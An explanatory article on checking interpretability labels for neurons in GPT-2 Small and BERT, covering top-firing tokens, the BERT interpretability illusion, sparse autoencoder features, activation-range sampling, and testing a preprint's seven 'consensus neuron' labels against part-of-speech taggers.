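# Checking neuron labels in language models against part-of-speech taggers and sparse autoencoder features

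## Neurons, top-firing tokens and the labels drawn from them

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks of stacked layers that each contain thousands of small computing units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of such a network do, very commonly label a neuron by finding the words on which its output is highest and describing what those words have in common. For example, they would label a neuron whose output is highest on "Monday" and "Thursday" a "days of the week" neuron.

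A name of this kind, called a role label, begins as a guess from a small sample. To check it, a researcher needs evidence that was not used to choose it, such as each word's part of speech, or the output of a second network that breaks the model's internal numbers into simpler parts.

### What a neuron computes

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient for this work because it is small. It has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. It reads text as tokens, which are common words, punctuation marks and fragments of rarer words. For each token it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. Each layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and contains 3,072 neurons.

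Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the formula for a whole MLP, and for a single neuron it comes down to three steps. The neuron multiplies each of the 768 numbers in the hidden state x by an input weight, sums the products and adds a constant b:

z = w · x + b

The result is large when the hidden state points the same way as the input weights. A fixed curve, the GELU, then turns z into the neuron's activation:

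a = GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The activation is about 1.95 at z = 2 and about −0.004 at z = −3, so large positive values stay almost unchanged and large negative ones become nearly zero. Between these extremes, the activation reaches its lowest value, about −0.17. Finally, the neuron multiplies its 768 output weights by the activation a, and the layer adds the product to the hidden state along with the contributions of the other 3,071 neurons.

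A neuron's input weights determine when it is active, and its output weights determine what it does when active. The formula does not tie the two sets of weights to each other. After layer 11, the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token, so the output weights of a neuron in that layer in effect raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others. Researchers can describe a neuron by its activations or by its output weights. Gurnee and colleagues use activations to describe one neuron, which is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and weights to describe another, which lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050 (years, in most text).

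### From top-firing tokens to a label

To study a neuron, a researcher runs the model over a corpus and saves the neuron's activation at every token. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) represents a neuron by this list of activations, though it uses the word "neuron" more broadly, for any single dimension of any component's output. The researcher usually also picks a threshold and counts the neuron as firing wherever its activation exceeds it, so the firing rate depends on the threshold chosen.

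Sorting the column puts the top-firing tokens first. The researcher reads them in their sentences, looks for a common thread and writes a phrase describing it. In an early example cited in the survey by Sajjad and colleagues, Kádár and colleagues (2017) took the 20 five-word stretches with the highest activations for each neuron and identified the shared concept by eye. Sajjad and colleagues consider visual inspection subjective, too slow for a whole network and difficult to apply to neurons with several roles, but still useful alongside other methods.

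Language models now do much of the labelling. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2. Each label's score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the label alone. Over 1,000 labels, probably less than 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8. Even these did poorly when Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a sample of 300 on sentences written for the purpose, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fitted its label, and only half of the strings on which it fired fitted the label.

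The same neuron can also have several labels. Neuronpedia, a public website that displays neurons and their activations, lists four for neuron 2011 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, none of them scored. One, written by a user, describes hypotheticals and qualifying phrases such as "except for"; another lists words like "barring" and "notwithstanding"; a third describes negation or the reversal of expectations; and the fourth, written by GPT-4 Turbo, describes uncertainty or conditions. The labels overlap, but they would lead to different predictions about whether the neuron fires on a sentence like "It may rain tomorrow".

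Some methods for labeling neurons also test the labels. In image recognition, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) treats each label as a hypothesis, generates new images that fit it, and measures whether the neuron responds to them. For text, grammar provides outside evidence that takes less work to obtain.

### Parts of speech, taggers and treebanks

A part-of-speech tag is the grammatical category of a word in its sentence. In "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", an example from Sajjad and colleagues, the two surnames are tagged as proper nouns, "receives" as a third-person singular present-tense verb, "in" and "of" as prepositions, "the" as a determiner and "capital" as a singular common noun. A neuron labelled "prepositions" should therefore fire on "in" and "of" and on no other words in this sentence.

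A tagger is a program, such as spaCy, that assigns these tags automatically. It has to use context, because many words belong to more than one category. "That" is a determiner in "that treaty" and a conjunction in "she said that he left". If "that" appears in a neuron's list of top-firing tokens, the list doesn't show which use makes the neuron fire more. A tagger can sort hundreds of thousands of cases in minutes, though it gets some of them wrong.

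A treebank is a corpus in which people made or corrected the tags. In the sentence "The old man the boats", "man" is the verb and "the old" are the people who crew the boats. A tagger may well mark "man" as a noun, since it nearly always is one, but a human annotator who has understood the sentence will mark it as a verb. Treebanks are much smaller than the text a tagger can cover, so they are mainly useful here for showing how much the tagger's mistakes could have affected a result.

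### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Part-of-speech tags can only test labels about grammar. A deeper problem is that a neuron may have no single meaning for a label to capture. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

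One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features of its text than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works if most features are rare, because two rare features seldom occur at the same token and interfere with each other. Bricken and colleagues use a toy calculation to show that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Their example has four equally common patterns, each followed by its own next token, and a model with one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires on one pattern, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two patterns, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training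 minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on two patterns.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to recover the separate features. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations at each token as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction the SAE has learned, and each f is the amount of that direction present at the token. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and large values of f, which leaves most values of f at zero. Each direction, together with its amount at every token, is an SAE feature. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, using 8 billion samples, and learned between 512 and 131,072 features.

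Suppose dialogue activates neuron A, Korean text activates neuron B, and citations activate both equally. Neuron A's top-firing tokens will then be a mix of dialogue and citations. An SAE with three directions can give each kind of text its own direction, with dialogue along A, Korean text along B, and citations halfway between them.

SAE features need labels too, and people and language models write them much as they do for neurons, from the tokens on which a feature is most active. On Neuronpedia, one language model labelled a feature from layer 11 of GPT-2 Small as articles and other grammatical elements, while another labelled it as articles or programming instructions. A different feature of the same SAE has one label about software exceptions and error messages and another about commas. A match between a neuron and an SAE feature is therefore useful only if it is based on the activations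 of both, since similar labels could just be similar guesses.

### Seven labelled neurons in GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint from April, describes the MLP in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small as a "routing program" of 27 named neurons. Seven of these, the "consensus" neurons, fire on most tokens. The more of them that fire on a token, the less often an eighth neuron, N2123 (number 2123 in the layer), is strongly active. Balogh interprets agreement among the seven as a sign of normal, predictable language, and strong N2123 activity as a sign of something exceptional.

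The data are 512,000 tokens from WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, in 500 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. A neuron counts as firing when its activation is above 0.1 or below -0.1. Appendix A of the preprint lists a label, a firing rate and some evidence for each consensus neuron.

| Neuron | Firing rate | Label | Evidence listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 88.4% | Clausal continuation | Inside a clause, "and", "but" and "also" set it off; it goes silent where clauses begin or end |
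| N2361 | 84.1% | Syntactic elaboration | Active on "fully", "neither", "that" and "while"; less than usual on "There" and "United" |
| N2460 | 86.0% | Relational embedding | In prepositional phrases, active on words such as "into", "per" and "an"; low on "According" (3.3%) |
| N2928 | 91.4% | Sequential structure | Active in lists, on ordinal numbers and in parallel constructions; its mean activation, 0.79, is the highest of the seven |
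| N1831 | 81.0% | Discourse coherence | Active on phrases that continue a topic; 77,000 "disagreement tokens" |
| N1245 | 85.5% | Argument structure | Marks semantic roles; the examples are "validity", "leadership" and "one of the" |
| N2600 | 79.2% | Concrete reference | Active on names, dates and the dollar sign; low on abstract adjectives, with "natural" at 1.8% and "social" at 3.1% |

The evidence for the labels is uneven. For N2 and N2361, it consists of specific words, which anyone can look up. For N1831, no words are listed, and the description "phrases that continue a topic" nearly repeats the label. The description of N1245, "marks semantic roles", is already an interpretation. The firing rates are also unusual for neurons with clear meanings. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that reappear when the same model is retrained from a different random start usually have clear meanings,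 and that they tend to be inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. Balogh's seven neurons are active nearly all the time, so there is less reason to expect clear meanings from them, though they could still have them.

Balogh gives three criteria for membership of the group:

- The neuron fires on more than 75% of all tokens.
- Its enrichment differs more than tenfold between the class of tokens that it favours most and the class that it favours least. Balogh uses Fisher's exact test, which measures how easily chance could produce so lopsided a split, with a correction for running many tests at once.
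- Its output weights point roughly the same way as the MLP's average output on high-consensus tokens. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and the bar is 0.4.

As worded, the cosine criterion takes the group for granted, because a high-consensus token is one on which most of the seven fire.

Balogh credits the selection to a paper from the month before, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), but that paper used a different procedure. It compared neurons' firing rates on tokens where a simple linear function could nearly replace the MLP and tokens where it could not, then picked the neurons whose rates differed most. N2, for instance, fires on 99.1% of the near-linear tokens and 26.1% of the highly nonlinear ones. The three criteria do not appear in that paper. It also uses a different threshold, counting only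 activations above +0.1. By that count, the seven neurons fire on 74.5% of tokens on average, so at least one must fire on less than 75%.

The April preprint partly addresses these minor problems with the selection. Balogh reports that applying the three criteria afresh to the 512,000 tokens recovers all seven neurons, which is decent evidence that the group is stable. But selecting neurons by a statistical test does not test their names, because the names are not part of the calculation. Renaming N2 "general punctuation", for example, would not change any figure in the selection.

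In March, Balogh labelled N2 "general punctuation", N2361 "subordinate clauses", N2460 "content words" and the other four neurons "default-ON". The label for N2361 had changed only mildly by April. The label for N2460 changed more, since the tokens that support its April label, "into" and "per", are function words, which are usually treated as the opposite of content words. N2's March label is also hard to reconcile with the April table, which lists N2 as silent at clause boundaries, where punctuation often stands.

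The March labels are after-the-fact descriptions based on inspection of the highest-firing tokens, and Balogh calls them "suggestive but not independently validated". Balogh writes that proper validation would compare them with an external part-of-speech tagger or with SAE features. Balogh keeps the labels as aids to interpretation and warns readers not to treat them as established facts.

The April preprint contains no such warning about the new labels and reports neither of the two checks. In the main text, Balogh states without qualification that each neuron monitors a distinct linguistic property. In the limitations appendix, he concedes that the characterizations may not hold for dialogue, code, poetry or legal text, and notes that the study examined neurons one at a time instead of using SAEs. Balogh does not claim to have validated the new labels, so they seem to have the same standing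 as the ones they replaced.

### Three claims that one label can carry

Before anyone can check the label "clausal continuation", they have to decide what it means. It might be a claim about N2's response (N2 fires while a clause is continuing), its effect (when N2 fires, tokens that continue a clause become more likely to come next), or its use (the model uses N2 to track whether a clause is still going, and would handle clauses worse without it).

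A feature can respond to one concept and promote another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition and pushes the model toward the concept of war. A label based on only one of these facts would be misleading, because the feature connects the two concepts by promoting phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In the paper's experiments, labels drawn from strongly activating text were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, while labels drawn from the tokens it promotes were usually better at predicting its influence on the model's output. Labelling procedures have begun to account for this difference. The prompt given to a language model in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes both kinds of evidence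 and an instruction to consider whether a feature is mainly about input, mainly about output, or neither, though it still puts the activating text first.

It is harder to show that a model uses the information in a neuron than to show that the neuron encodes it. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a neuron whose label is about years. The neuron may fire on every year in a corpus, yet the model might complete "The year after 2023 is" equally well whatever the neuron's activation. The only way to find out is to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

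Nearly all the evidence in Balogh's table is about which words each neuron fires on. The same appendix has a little evidence about the neurons' effect on the output. The output weights of N2, N2361, N2460, N2928, N1831 and N1245 have cosine similarities between 0.52 and 0.73 with one another, so these neurons push the next-token scores in broadly similar directions, regardless of which words activate them. This fits poorly with giving them six different names. Only N2600 pushes the scores in a different direction. The word "monitors" suggests that the model uses what these neurons detect, but Balogh calls the routing program "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that the firing pattern indicates how the layer is treating a token without any one neuron controlling the treatment.

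## How a short list of top tokens can suggest the wrong label

Balogh calls N2 a "clausal continuation" neuron based on a handful of words from 512,000 tokens of text. Lists this short are normal. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the labels on Neuronpedia seem to follow the method of Bills and colleagues, which shows a language model the top-activating samples, and earlier work found little benefit in showing more than 5 to 10 of them. A newer method, MaxAct*, saves the 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 samples from them.

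The top 20 tokens out of 512,000 are 0.004% of the data, but the bigger problem is that they all come from the high end of the activation range. Twenty random tokens would give a rough picture of the whole corpus, and a larger random sample would give a better one. A researcher who reads the top 40 tokens instead still sees only the high end.

Here is an invented neuron that looks pure at the top and mixed in the middle:

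| Activation | Tokens | Average activation | Conjunctions ("and", "but", "or") | Share of conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 200 | 4.5 | 190 | 95% |
| 2 to 4 | 9,800 | 2.5 | 3,920 | 40% |
| 0.1 to 2 | 190,000 | 0.5 | 7,600 | 4% |
| Below 0.1 | 312,000 | about 0 | 3,120 | 1% |

About 19 of the top 20 tokens would be conjunctions, so a careful reader would label this a conjunction neuron. But with a threshold of 0.1, it fires on 200,000 tokens, and only 6% of them are conjunctions. The label has some basis, since the neuron fires on 79% of conjunctions compared with 39% of all tokens, but it leaves out most of what the neuron does. If the other tokens with activations between 2 and 4 were commas and relative pronouns, "places where a new phrase can begin" would be a better label.

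Over the whole corpus, the 200 tokens with activations above 4 supply less than 1% of this neuron's total activation, while the tokens with activations between 0.1 and 2 supply almost 80%. The argument for using the short list, that strong activations matter most, holds only for single tokens, where the neuron's output weights are multiplied by its activation.

Balogh's seven neurons also fire mostly at moderate levels. In the March preprint, Balogh reports that they exceed 0.1 on an average of 74.5% of tokens, 0.5 on 50.9% and 1.0 on 23.4%. More than two thirds of their positive firings are therefore below 1.0, and a list of top tokens doesn't show these. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* compares a neuron's top activations with its median activation, and treats a low ratio as a sign that the neuron has no clear preference. A threshold of 10 worked best on an image network. Since the median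 for Balogh's neurons is about 0.5, their top activations would have to reach about 5 to meet that threshold. This is only a rough guide, because thresholds from 4 to 12 gave nearly the same results on images and nobody tuned the figure for text.

### Labels that stop fitting further down

Researchers who study image networks have looked below the top activations more often, and have found real cases like the invented one. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), automatic labels fit the top 0.1% of images quite well, but images from the top 1% and top 5% often show different concepts that are only slightly related to the label. Labels for simple properties such as colour fit these images better. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron that activates most strongly on snow and less strongly on dogs, so methods that explain only the top activations miss the dogs.

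This happens in more than a few odd neurons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that, in an experiment on 100 randomly chosen units of an image network, the mix of labels changed as the range of activations studied widened. The middle of the range can also contain the information a researcher most needs. In a demonstration in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), a known bias in the model was visible in examples from the middle but not in the top examples.

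The top examples aren't mathematically guaranteed to be representative, either. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) explains how someone could deliberately build a network in which a unit's top images don't match what the unit usually selects. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce this mismatch, so the result is a reason to check a label but doesn't show that most labels are wrong.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

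A list of top examples also depends on the corpus it comes from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, while looking for meaningful neurons in the language model BERT. BERT adds a special marker to the start of each sentence, and the final layer's hidden state at that marker, a list of 768 numbers, can serve as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a position in this list rather than an MLP neuron, so they ranked whole sentences instead of tokens.

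They used 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they took the ten sentences in a given source that activated it most.

The top Quora sentences for neuron 221 are questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences begin with a date and describe an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, someone takes an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who saw only the Quora questions could reasonably have labeled this a song neuron.

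To see how common such patterns were, annotators judged sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set. Each set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers), or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which source a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Type of set | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences fitting the pattern |
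|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8% | 6.8 of 10 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 18% | 6.9 of 10 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) | 38% | 5.1 of 10 |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns they found. But the patterns changed with the source, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten is weak evidence that a particular neuron has a role of its own.

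Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes, one of which is that each source covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's source from the 768 numbers in its hidden state, which means the sources occupy different regions of the space of possible hidden states. The top sentences in any direction come from the edge of whichever region the researcher is searching.

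Those sentences also resemble one another because BERT gives similar sentences similar hidden states. Ten sentences from the same edge therefore often share a topic, whichever direction led there. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from each of these sentences to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two distributions, where 1 means they are identical, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are low, so closeness probably isn't the whole explanation.

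The remaining cause is the annotators. One recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another recorded 1.6, so some patterns may depend more on the annotator than on the sentences.

Another partial explanation is that a few strange sentences take up many of the places in the top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora sentences that lie furthest from the others account for 48% of these places. However, the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed this 1%, and when they removed the furthest 10%.

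### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept by where, if anywhere, a direction in the hidden states has a stable meaning. A **global** concept has a direction that keeps its meaning everywhere. If mathematics were a global concept, moving along its direction from any starting point would tend to lead to more sentences about mathematics. A **dataset-level** concept has a direction that keeps its meaning only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A **local** concept has no such direction. If mathematics were local, sentences about it would form a cluster, but no direction would lead steadily to more of them.

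Ten top sentences about mathematics could come from any of these. To tell them apart, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences for each neuron into five groups, from lowest to highest activation, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. They then looked for tokens whose frequency rose or fell steadily across all five groups. By chance, this should happen for about 1.7% of token-neuron pairs.

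It happened for between 23% and 30% of pairs within a single source, and for only 1.9% of pairs in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so BERT does seem to have some global directions. But fewer than one in ten of the relationships found in one source held in all of them. The tokens that most often passed include "can", "is", "are" and "that", which are grammatical words rather than the topics that stood out in the top-ten lists.

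The result for random directions may not carry over to MLP neurons. GELU acts on each MLP neuron separately, which makes a model somewhat more likely to represent meaning in individual neurons, and no such function acts on the positions of BERT's hidden state. The dependence on the source text is harder to dismiss, since both of Balogh's preprints use only WikiText-103. N2600 has the label "concrete reference" partly because it is active on the dollar sign. In an encyclopedia that sign nearly always means money, but in a shell script (a file of commands for a computer) it marks a variable. If N2600 fires just as strongly there, the label needs to change or at least be limited to encyclopedic prose.

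### Labels from twenty children's stories

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) labeled neurons using text from a much narrower corpus. They trained small models on short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a three-year-old would probably know. To make the stories less repetitive, they asked for each one to include a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 basic words, and often a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending. The stories still have similar plots, sentences and characters.

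Eldan and Li ran 20 stories, or about 8,000 tokens, through a model with 1 million parameters and looked at the tokens with the highest activations in its MLP neurons, the same type Balogh studied. They describe one neuron as active on pronouns that are the subject of a sentence, another on actions and a third on adjectives. They chose these three by position in the layer, which is arbitrary, so they did not pick out unusually tidy examples. They chose a fourth because it had the highest activation of any neuron, and it seems to respond to the protagonist's first appearance in a story.

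The sentences they print would support other labels too:

- **Subject pronouns.** In all six sentences, a character says "I" or "we" in quoted speech. The neuron might respond to first-person pronouns, or to the start of someone's speech.
- **Actions.** Four of the six sentences contain "push" or "pushed", and two describe someone pushing and pulling a box that will not open. The neuron might respond mainly to physical effort.
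- **The protagonist's first appearance.** All five sentences introduce a character with the word "named", as in "a modest girl named Sue". The neuron might respond to any name after "named", or to any name near the start of a text.

A researcher could distinguish between these possibilities by writing new stories. One story could introduce its hero without "named" and then use "named" for a minor character near the end. For the pronoun neuron, "you" is a useful test word because it looks the same as a subject ("you saw her") and as an object ("she saw you"). If the neuron fires equally on both, the grammatical label is wrong, and a simpler explanation is that the neuron responds to the word itself.

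The small model learned only from these stories, so a label that is accurate on many new stories describes the neuron well in the setting for which Eldan and Li trained the model. A broader claim, such as that the model has a general detector for subject pronouns, would need to be tested on more varied text, like newspapers or code.

Eldan and Li also examined two neurons in GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found no apparent role for either. They present the contrast as preliminary evidence that small models trained on simple text are easier to interpret. The corpus could explain part of the contrast, because they used children's stories for both models. A GPT2-XL neuron that responds to legal language would have nothing to respond to in those stories, so its top tokens would look random even if it had a clear role.

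### Sampling across the activation range

One remedy is to read tokens from the whole range of activations. There are two common ways to divide this range. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* uses eight bands of equal width between zero and the neuron's maximum activation, so the upper bands contain far fewer inputs than the lower ones. *DECODE* (2026), which studies SAE features in Google's Gemma-2-9b model, divides a feature's activating examples into four groups by activation strength and takes five examples from each.

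Suppose a researcher sorted the invented conjunction neuron's tokens by activation and split them into four equal-sized groups. The 200 strongest tokens would share the top group with 49,800 others, and five random draws from that group would include one of the 200 only about 2% of the time. Equal-sized groups can therefore miss the peak, while bands covering equal ranges of activation include it but make it look more important than it is. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) favours even spacing between the lowest and highest activations for image networks, because most of their activations are near zero and equal shares of the data would mostly sample those.

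A researcher can get the benefit of both by sampling each band separately and then weighting the results by the number of tokens in each band. For the invented neuron, the share of firings that are conjunctions is:

(200 × 0.95 + 9,800 × 0.40 + 190,000 × 0.04) ÷ 200,000 = 0.059

Fifty tokens from each band would be enough to estimate this figure roughly and to show that the label fits 6% of firings, not 95%.

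The sample should also include tokens on which the neuron does not fire. *DECODE* adds random non-activating examples because activating examples alone can't show whether the label also fits text that leaves the feature inactive. Such examples are especially useful for neurons that are nearly always on. For N2, the about 59,000 tokens on which it does not fire may be more informative than its top tokens.

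Weak activations of SAE features are harder to interpret than strong ones, but they are not pure noise, so the top tokens may miss part of what a feature responds to. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people and language models had to spot the text that did not belong in a group of texts that activate a feature. People were right 78% of the time for the strongest activations, and accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest tenth of activations than for the weakest. When the odd text out also activated the feature, but at a different strength, larger differences in strength made it easier to spot. This suggests that what a feature responds to changes gradually with activation strength. Neurons may well be messier than SAE features, because SAE training pushes features to be inactive on most tokens.

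### Sampling across corpora

Sampling the whole range of one corpus does not help if the corpus is narrow. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. For Balogh's neurons, this could mean reading separate samples from Wikipedia, conversations, fiction and code. If the samples were pooled, the top tokens might all come from the source with the highest activations.

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that some neurons may not be subject to the illusion. They study next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match one token in the model's vocabulary. They find these neurons by taking the dot product of each neuron's output weights with every token's vector and keeping the neurons with the highest maximum scores. When such a neuron is strongly active, its matching token is usually the model's top prediction. A label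 like "predicts 'go'" therefore starts from the weights, which don't change with the text the model is reading.

Neo and colleagues also use varied text. They ran 10,000 passages from The Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing, through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. Of the 50 sets whose sources they report, all drew on at least two parts of The Pile, and 37 drew on three to five. One neuron in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small predicts "then", and someone reading only Wikipedia passages would be unlikely to discover that it activates strongly on shell scripts, where "then" follows "if".

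The argument is reasonable, but it supports only a label for what the neuron predicts. Finding the contexts in which the neuron is active still requires examples. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations came from only one type of text, and that they studied only the top of the activation range. The argument also gives little support to Balogh's labels, which mostly describe what activates each neuron. Six of the seven neurons have similar output weights, so labels based on those weights would hardly distinguish them.

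### Negative activations

Even a varied list of top tokens leaves out the negative activations that GELU produces. SiLU, a similar curve used in many newer models, also produces them, down to about −0.28. A negative activation makes the layer subtract the neuron's output weights instead of adding them, which pushes the prediction in the opposite direction.

In the April preprint, Balogh began to count activations below −0.1 as firing. N2600's firing rate there is 79% of tokens, while the counts in the March preprint imply about 57%. The two samples are nearly the same size and come from the same corpus, so negative activations probably account for most of the difference. If so, on more than a quarter of the tokens where N2600 "fires", it subtracts a little of the output that it adds on names and dates. The label "concrete reference" does not distinguish these tokens from the names and dates.

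The April rule also treats some negative inputs oddly. It counts a neuron as firing if its input z, before GELU, is above about 0.18 or between about −1.5 and −0.25. A token with z = −1 therefore counts, while a token with z = −3, which matches the neuron's input weights less well, does not.

The figures for N2123, the exception neuron, are harder to explain. In the March figures, its activation exceeded +0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and +1.0 on 6.2%. In April, Balogh gives 70.9% for activations beyond 0.1 in either direction and 11.3% for activations above +1.0. Negative activations could account for the rise to 70.9%, but not for the near doubling of the share above +1.0. Anyone reusing these rates should recompute them from the model, counting positive and negative activations separately.

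With plain GELU, negative activations are small, and only intervention experiments can show whether the model relies on them. They can be large in many newer models, which use gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies the output of SiLU by a second number computed from the hidden state. The second number can be positive or negative, so a neuron can be as strongly active at −5 as at +5. The tokens with its most negative activations then need a separate list, and possibly a different label.

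## Checking a label against a part-of-speech tagger

Sampling from the whole activation range and from several corpora improves a neuron's label, but the label still comes from reading examples. If the label concerns grammar, a researcher can use a part-of-speech tagger to test it on every token of a corpus. The researcher pairs the neuron's activation at each token with the tag of the word containing that token, then measures how strongly activation and tag are associated.

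### Writing the label as a prediction about tags

A researcher has to make the prediction before tagging the text. Someone who tags first and then looks for a match can choose from the 17 categories in the universal tag set, and one of them will usually fit a little. spaCy can produce these tags, and *Counting trees* (2025), a study of syntax in speech and writing, lists all of them. The set separates common nouns from proper nouns, main verbs from auxiliaries, and coordinating conjunctions such as "and" from subordinating ones such as "while".

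The researcher writes down the tags on which the neuron should be more active than usual and those on which it should be less active. They also decide whether the current word's tag counts or the next word's, and how strong the association must be for the label to survive. Here is one possible translation of Balogh's labels:

| Neuron | Label | More active on | Less active on | What the tags miss |
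|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Clausal continuation | Coordinating conjunctions | Punctuation | Whether a conjunction joins clauses or single words |
| N2361 | Syntactic elaboration | Subordinating conjunctions, adverbs | Proper nouns | Whether the phrase elaborates on anything |
| N2460 | Relational embedding | Prepositions | No clear prediction | Whether a determiner is inside a prepositional phrase |
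| N2928 | Sequential structure | Numerals | No clear prediction | Lists and parallel constructions |
| N2600 | Concrete reference | Proper nouns, numerals, symbols | Adjectives | Whether an adjective is abstract |

N1831 ("discourse coherence") and N1245 ("argument structure") are missing because no tag corresponds to either label.

Even for N2, the conjunction tag is a loose fit. Balogh cites N2's firing on "and", "but" and "also" as evidence, but "also" is an adverb. If N2 is active inside clauses and silent where they begin or end, it should also fire more reliably on the "and" in "salt and pepper" than on an "and" that opens a new clause. A dependency parser, which marks the word that each word attaches to, can roughly separate these cases, so it tests the label more directly than the tag does. *Treebank Statistics*, from the multilingual Universal Dependencies project, gives figures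 for a treebank of English web text in which 43% of coordinating conjunctions attach to a verb and 29% to a common noun. Attaching to a verb doesn't always mean introducing a new subject, as with the "and" in "she sang and danced".

### Matching tags to tokens

The test needs held-out text, meaning text that wasn't used to choose the label. Balogh's labels could first be tested on other articles from WikiText-103, then on other kinds of text.

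The tagger uses the whole sentence, while GPT-2 uses only the current word and those before it. In "The old man the boats", the words that show "man" is a verb come after it, so a GPT-2 neuron that responds to verbs would probably not activate on "man". Some mismatches between tags and activations therefore occur because GPT-2 lacks the later words, and they are not evidence that the label is wrong.

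Tags belong to words and activations belong to tokens, which causes trouble whenever GPT-2 splits a word into pieces. The researcher has to choose which piece represents the word:

- The first piece comes before the model has read the rest of the word. A piece like "un" could begin an adjective, a verb or a noun, so this choice can make a real grammatical neuron look weak.
- The last piece comes after the model has read the whole word, which makes it the better default for a label about the current word. The cost is that any activity on the earlier pieces disappears from the data.
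- Giving every piece the word's tag keeps all the data but counts long words several times, so rare names weigh more than they should.
- Counting the word as a hit if any piece fires is a bad choice for a neuron like N2. If it fired independently on 88.4% of tokens, it would fire on at least one piece of a three-piece word 99.8% of the time.

The choice hardly affects conjunctions, which are nearly always single tokens, but it does affect the words they are compared with. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond differently to the same letters depending on whether they form a whole word, begin one or sit in the middle of one. They also point out that a common word such as "on" can have four different tokens, because it may or may not be capitalized and may or may not follow a space. A script that looks up only one of these tokens will miss some of the word's occurrences.

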